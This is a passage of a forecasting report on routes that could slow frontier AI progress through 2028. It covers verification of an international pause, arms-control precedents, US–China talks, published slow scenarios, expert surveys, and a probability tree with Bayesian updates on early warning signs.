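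A stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research, while leaving today's AI applications in use.

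### Can countries verify a pause?

The strongest argument that a slowdown could hold between rival countries is that frontier AI needs equipment that is hard to hide. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, only a few factories make them, and most of the chips sit in enormous data centres. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in sites large enough for countries to declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Analysts expect hyperscalers to spend $1.1 trillion in 2027, and at that level of spending, monitoring would add $1 billion to $11 billion a year.

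Spreading training over ordinary computers would not get around inspections either. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised training run reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, even with specialised AI chips. Training one frontier model this way would take an estimated 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

But the equipment for monitoring chip activity is still one to two years from being ready, so an agreement reached during a crisis would have to begin without it. *Additional research for Plan A* reports internal disagreement and substantial uncertainty about secret projects. Better algorithms would also make training runs harder for inspectors to find. If efficiency tripled every year, the runs they must detect would shrink to less than 1% of their present size after five years. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges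 that an agreement between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once ordinary academic hardware can train a dangerous model.

Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable methods for verifying some agreements but expects severe political difficulty over AI in weapons and other sensitive devices. Inspections can also reveal military or commercial secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. The model counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so it probably understates the burden.

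With a year or two of preparation, countries could probably verify a ban on large training runs. Verifying a ban on algorithmic research would be much harder, because inspectors would have to find and judge small experiments.

Countries might also hold back without inspections. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a scenario where each country threatens to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead. This works only if countries can see one another's projects and those projects are insecure enough to sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

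### Arms-control and environmental precedents

Rival powers have limited dangerous technologies before. The American–Soviet START treaty and its successor, New START, restrained nuclear arsenals for decades, though Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. American officials who assessed START in 1989 treated detecting a violation, judging its importance and having time to respond as separate problems. Gan's response window measures that time. Unlike a limited stock of missiles, a paused AI programme can become more dangerous merely because time passes, since every month it could resume with more compute.

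Monitoring can expose secret cheating on an agreement, but it cannot stop a government from leaving openly. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after joining it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had detailed inspections, but the United States withdrew about two years after it took effect, while inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance.

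Environmental agreements have attracted far more members than the nuclear treaties. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. Companies could switch to substitutes, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The Paris Agreement also has nearly universal membership, but countries set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. An AI pause would need only a few countries to agree, which makes cooperation easier. But frontier AI has no close substitute, and a country that cheated could gain much more. The nuclear treaties are therefore the closer precedent, and they suggest that an agreement could last for years but might collapse for reasons unrelated to AI.

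### Official US–China talks

By early December 2026, the United States and China had held talks on AI risks but had announced no talks on slowing development. When American AI executives called for a slower pace in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day, the spokesperson backed stronger safeguards and a leading role for the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

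At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

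Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on basic safety measures. Bessent afterwards described a rule that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule would not delay any model. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

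Trump's term runs until January 2029, so an agreement before then would probably require a serious incident that changed his mind. There is roughly a 5% chance that the two countries agree on verified limits to frontier development by the end of 2028. Because monitoring would take a year or two to set up, there is perhaps a 2% chance that such an agreement delays frontier capability by at least three months in that period.

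## Combining the routes into one forecast

The delays from caution, falling returns, short supply and divided governance cannot simply be added up, because several of these routes limit the same input, research compute, and one event can start two of them at once.

### The binding-constraint rule

When several limits apply to the same quantity, only the tightest one matters. For research compute,

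growth = min(what developers want, what supply allows, what the law allows)

Suppose developers would increase their compute fourfold a year without limits, but chips and power allow only twofold growth and a new law allows 2.5-fold growth. Compute then grows twofold a year with or without the law, so the law adds no delay. Under the proportional rule, the limit on chips and power halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because log 2 is half of log 4, and a doubling time of four months becomes eight.

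If supply later allowed threefold growth, the law would become the binding constraint. Log 2.5 is about 66% of log 4, so the doubling time would be six months. A forecaster who multiplied the two slowdowns would predict 12 months, which is wrong in both situations.

Limits on different quantities multiply. If compute growth halves and each increase in compute achieves 10% less, progress runs at 45% of its old pace (0.5 × 0.9). A cap on the share of compute that goes to research also causes a longer delay when compute grows more slowly. In the earlier example, cutting that share from 64% to 15% set a company back 13 months when its total compute grew fourfold a year. If its compute only doubled each year, the company would need 25 months to regain its earlier amount of research compute.

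Limits that apply at different times can delay progress by more than the sum of their separate delays. If developers lose six months of progress to a pause in 2027 and a chip shortage then cuts their pace to 55% of normal, they need about 11 months to make up the loss.

### How one route changes another

An investment slump probably makes deliberate limits less likely. Companies that are already cutting back would resist rules less, but governments would also have less reason to impose them. In one scenario in *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, talk of an arms race fades as funding dries up and progress stalls, and policymakers stop expecting AI to give any country a decisive military edge.

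A serious incident strengthens the case for limits, but even a strict response may not slow progress at the frontier. Elsewhere in the same scenario, a research group removes the safeguards from a capable open-weight model, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. The United States, the European Union and China hastily pass matching laws, but these ban only the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and companies go on to release stronger closed models.

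*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports estimates from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same experts repeatedly. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. These estimates imply a chance of about 15% by 2031. The 40% used earlier for a much worse incident by the end of 2028 also covers less destructive events than these, but it may be too high. Replacing it with 15% lowers the chance of a lasting limit through this route from 8% to 3%.

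The panel also gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. The chance of slower frontier progress could be much lower, because a company can keep training a model it isn't allowed to release.

Division between countries makes joint caution harder and can also raise spending on AI. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), notes that fragmentation could limit access to compute, data and skilled staff or trigger large national investments. It describes the direction and size of the effect as uncertain. A forecaster who expects relations to worsen should therefore assign a lower probability to an agreement, raise expected spending and allow for any loss of access to these resources.

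### What the published slow scenarios assume

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research, interviewed experts and extrapolated trends, using information up to October 2025. They describe four trajectories to 2030 and give no probabilities, although the experts they consulted mostly expected an outcome between the second and third. The figures are the length of software task that AI would complete with a 50% success rate in mid-2030.

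| Trajectory | Assumption | Software tasks in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Task length doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Task length doubles every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Over a month |

These are 24-hour days, so "2 days" means 48 hours of human work, or six ordinary working days.

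The Progress Slows trajectory is logarithmic growth in the strict sense. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 30% longer, the number of doublings after t months is

n = ln(1 + 0.3 · t / T) / ln 1.3

The number of doublings therefore rises with the logarithm of time, and so does a capability index that gains the same amount from each doubling.

The British government developed its scenarios through a more elaborate process. In 2023, GO-Science consulted over 70 experts and chose five factors that were important and uncertain. Two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 32 combinations. The team discarded implausible combinations until 13 remained, and the experts voted to select the final five. For the 2026 edition, GO-Science added labour displacement as a sixth factor and rewrote every scenario. Neither edition estimates how likely the scenarios are.

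The five scenarios fall into three capability levels. Progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". It continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", where AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including tasks that take a person a month. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

CFG built its five scenarios by asking whether automated research speeds up progress and whether one actor dominates development. Each scenario has two endings. "Plateau" is the slow scenario and runs to 2029.

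| Slow scenario | What slows progress | What AI can do | Passed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Falling returns or a drop in investment | 4-hour software tasks | Yes |
| Progress Slows | Maturing methods, then weaker investment | 48-hour software tasks | Probably |
| Slow Burn | Limits on compute, data and current designs | Days-long software tasks, work of a competent assistant | Partly |
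| Open Frontier | Conflict that disrupts chip supplies | Same as Slow Burn | Partly |
| Plateau | Shortage of good data, then of funding | Useful narrow tools, unreliable general agents | Largely |

Hobbs and colleagues also include public caution or policy among several possible causes of both their slow cases. In Progress Slows, weak returns lead investors to spend less, which then limits compute. A forecaster who adds one delay for falling returns and another for lost investment could count that sequence twice. The two British slow cases have the same capabilities but different causes, so a forecaster could not tell from the level of AI in 2030 which route had slowed it.

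METR's 12-hour time horizon for February 2026 was three times the level at which progress stalls in the OECD's first scenario. If the frontier passed 16 hours in May and kept doubling every four months, it reached 48 hours in mid-November. At that pace, it would reach 24 days, the level in the Progress Continues scenario, in early 2028, more than two years ahead of that scenario.

The 48-hour figure is an extrapolation and applies only to software tasks that a computer can score. Naam found much shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google, which suggests that AI does considerably worse on ordinary work. Progress Slows also describes AI driving for ten hours without human help, but METR's tests do not cover driving.

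In Plateau, capabilities have levelled off by late 2026, which did not happen. In one of its endings, the plateau lasts only until 2027, when a company's gamble on a training run five times larger than any public model's succeeds and rapid progress resumes.

A forecaster can still use the slow cases by applying their growth rates from today onward instead of using their levels for 2030. Starting from a four-month doubling time in December 2026, the OECD's 30% rule gives 3.9 doublings by the end of 2028 instead of six. The sixth doubling comes after 51 months rather than 24.

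### What surveys say about slow progress

Surveys supply the probabilities that the scenario sets leave out, although their questions differ. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked directly how likely slow progress is. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title (2026) gives the study's sample sizes, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists its results for slow progress.

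| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic effects, October 2025 to February 2026 | 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters, 401 members of the public | How likely is each of three scenarios to match AI in 2030 best? | Slow progress: 39%, 38%, 45% and 41% |
| LEAP, 2025 | AI experts | What share of the panel will choose each scenario at the end of 2030? | Slow 28%, rapid 23% |
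| LEAP, April to May 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters, the public | What will be the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026? | 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours |

The 28% that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes from LEAP is a forecast of the share of the panel that will judge progress to have been slow, not the probability of slow progress. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 28% of the panel to judge it slow. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute first reported these shares as probabilities and changed the wording after a critic objected.

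In the survey on economic effects, the 38% to 45% are probabilities of the slow scenario, which describes a level of capability, not a slowdown. In that scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people. Late-2026 models probably meet the software condition on benchmarks, but perhaps not on real freelance work. Respondents had to choose the scenario that fitted best overall, so someone who expected rapid progress in software but little in robotics might still have chosen the slow one.

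LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon suggest that panels underestimate how fast AI will progress. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. The panel's experts had expected a horizon of about that length by December, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. If the frontier horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours by the end of October 2026.

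*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, anchoring and the choice of respondents as common weaknesses of expert surveys. It also reports that the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in a large survey published in 2018 to 2047 in another conducted in 2023. The survey on economic effects closed in February 2026, before most of the year's progress. About 40% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the chance that AI in 2030 will match the slow scenario.

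### A probability tree

The tree below estimates the delay in reaching the capability that frontier AI would have at the end of 2028 if research compute kept growing fourfold a year and returns stayed constant. Its weights are illustrative, and a forecaster should replace them.

The forecast first splits on how fast compute grows from 2028, since supply should allow fourfold growth until then. There is a 25% chance that this growth continues and a 55% chance that it falls to twofold. The remaining 20% is for a slump, in which compute grows 1.5-fold and returns are 10% lower. Falling returns and lost investment share one branch because either could cause the other.

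If both compute and labour limit research, halving compute growth leaves 55% of the old pace. By the same calculation, 1.5-fold growth leaves 36%, and lower returns reduce that to 33%.

The second split is whether governments or companies adopt a limit that costs six months of progress before 2028. The chance is 24% if compute keeps growing fourfold, 18% if growth halves and 10% in a slump, which averages to the earlier estimate of 18%. Twelve months of progress remain at the start of 2028 without a limit, and 18 months with one. Hence

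delay = (months of progress remaining / pace) − 12

| Compute growth from 2028 | Limit before 2028? | Probability | Pace from 2028 | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | No | 19.0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fourfold | Yes | 6.0% | 1.00 | 6 |
| Twofold | No | 45.1% | 0.55 | 10 |
| Twofold | Yes | 9.9% | 0.55 | 21 |
| Slump | No | 18.0% | 0.33 | 25 |
| Slump | Yes | 2.0% | 0.33 | 43 |

The median is the delay at which the running total of probabilities, added from the shortest delay upwards, passes 50%. The first two rows make 25% and the third brings the total to 70%, so the median delay is 10 months. The mean, which weights each delay by its probability, is 12 months. It is higher because a few branches have very long delays.

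The link between a slump and caution has little effect on most of the forecast. If the chance of a limit were 18% in every branch, the mean delay would still be about 12 months, and only the chance of a 43-month delay would change much, from 2% to nearly 4%.

The result is much more sensitive to what limits research. The median rises to 12 months if compute is the only limit, and falls to about four months if labour can fully replace compute. The result also depends on the first split, and the median would be no more than six months if the chance of continued fourfold growth were 55% instead of 25%.

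The 25-month delay in a slump is based on the assumption that investment stays weak for about three years. If compute growth recovered to twofold after two years, the delay would shrink to about 20 months. Restricted exchange has no branch of its own because, even at the top of its central range, it would add only about five weeks of delay over two years.

Each milestone needs its own tree, because a limit can delay only the milestones that come after it. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, a compute shortage in 2028 would come too late to delay it. The tree also measures delay against today's pace, so if AI speeds up research further, even a delayed capability could arrive before the end of 2028.

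### Early signs and false alarms

New evidence should change the weights according to how much better one branch explains it than the others. In terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't,

new odds = old odds × ratio

where the ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the route is slowing progress than if it isn't. The ratios in the table are judgements.

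| Route and present chance | Early sign | Likely false alarm | Ratio | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate limit, 18% | Congress passes a law that covers training and internal use | A rule on public release, or another statement by executives | 4 | 47% |
| Slower supply of compute from 2028, 75% | Hyperscalers plan flat spending for 2028 | A fall in share prices, or one company's cut | 3 | 90% |
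| Falling returns and a slump, 20% | New models from several developers fall below trend while research spending keeps growing | Saturated benchmarks, unreleased models or a changed test | 3 | 43% |
| Verified US–China limits, 5% | Both governments name inspectors and declare their data centres | A summit statement or a new hotline | 10 | 34% |
| Restricted exchange, 5% | After a visa restriction, developers with many foreign staff slow more than others | Chinese models fall further behind | 4 | 17% |

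The second row would hardly change the median delay, because slower supply is already the most likely outcome. The opposite news, that hyperscalers planned to spend far above the consensus, would matter more. With a ratio of one third, it would cut the chance of slower supply from 75% to 50% and the median delay to between six and ten months.

A law covering training would raise the mean delay to about 14 months, and clear evidence of falling returns would raise it to about 16, but either would leave the median near 10 months. Either development should therefore greatly change plans for the worst case but hardly change an estimate of the single most likely date.

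A false alarm is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to one. For example, the US order of June 2026 that restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models did not meet LEAP's definition of a restricted release, because Anthropic had already released them. The order was a sign that the government was willing to intervene, but hardly evidence of slower progress at the frontier.

Readings with a common cause should count only once. Cheaper chip rentals, flat spending plans and cancelled data centres could all result from the same slump. If each had a likelihood ratio of three, multiplying the ratios would raise the chance of a slump from 20% to 87%, although together the readings might justify little more than 43%. Evidence already used to set the branch weights should not be counted again either. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is one reason the slump branch starts at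 only 20%, so it should not lower that figure further.
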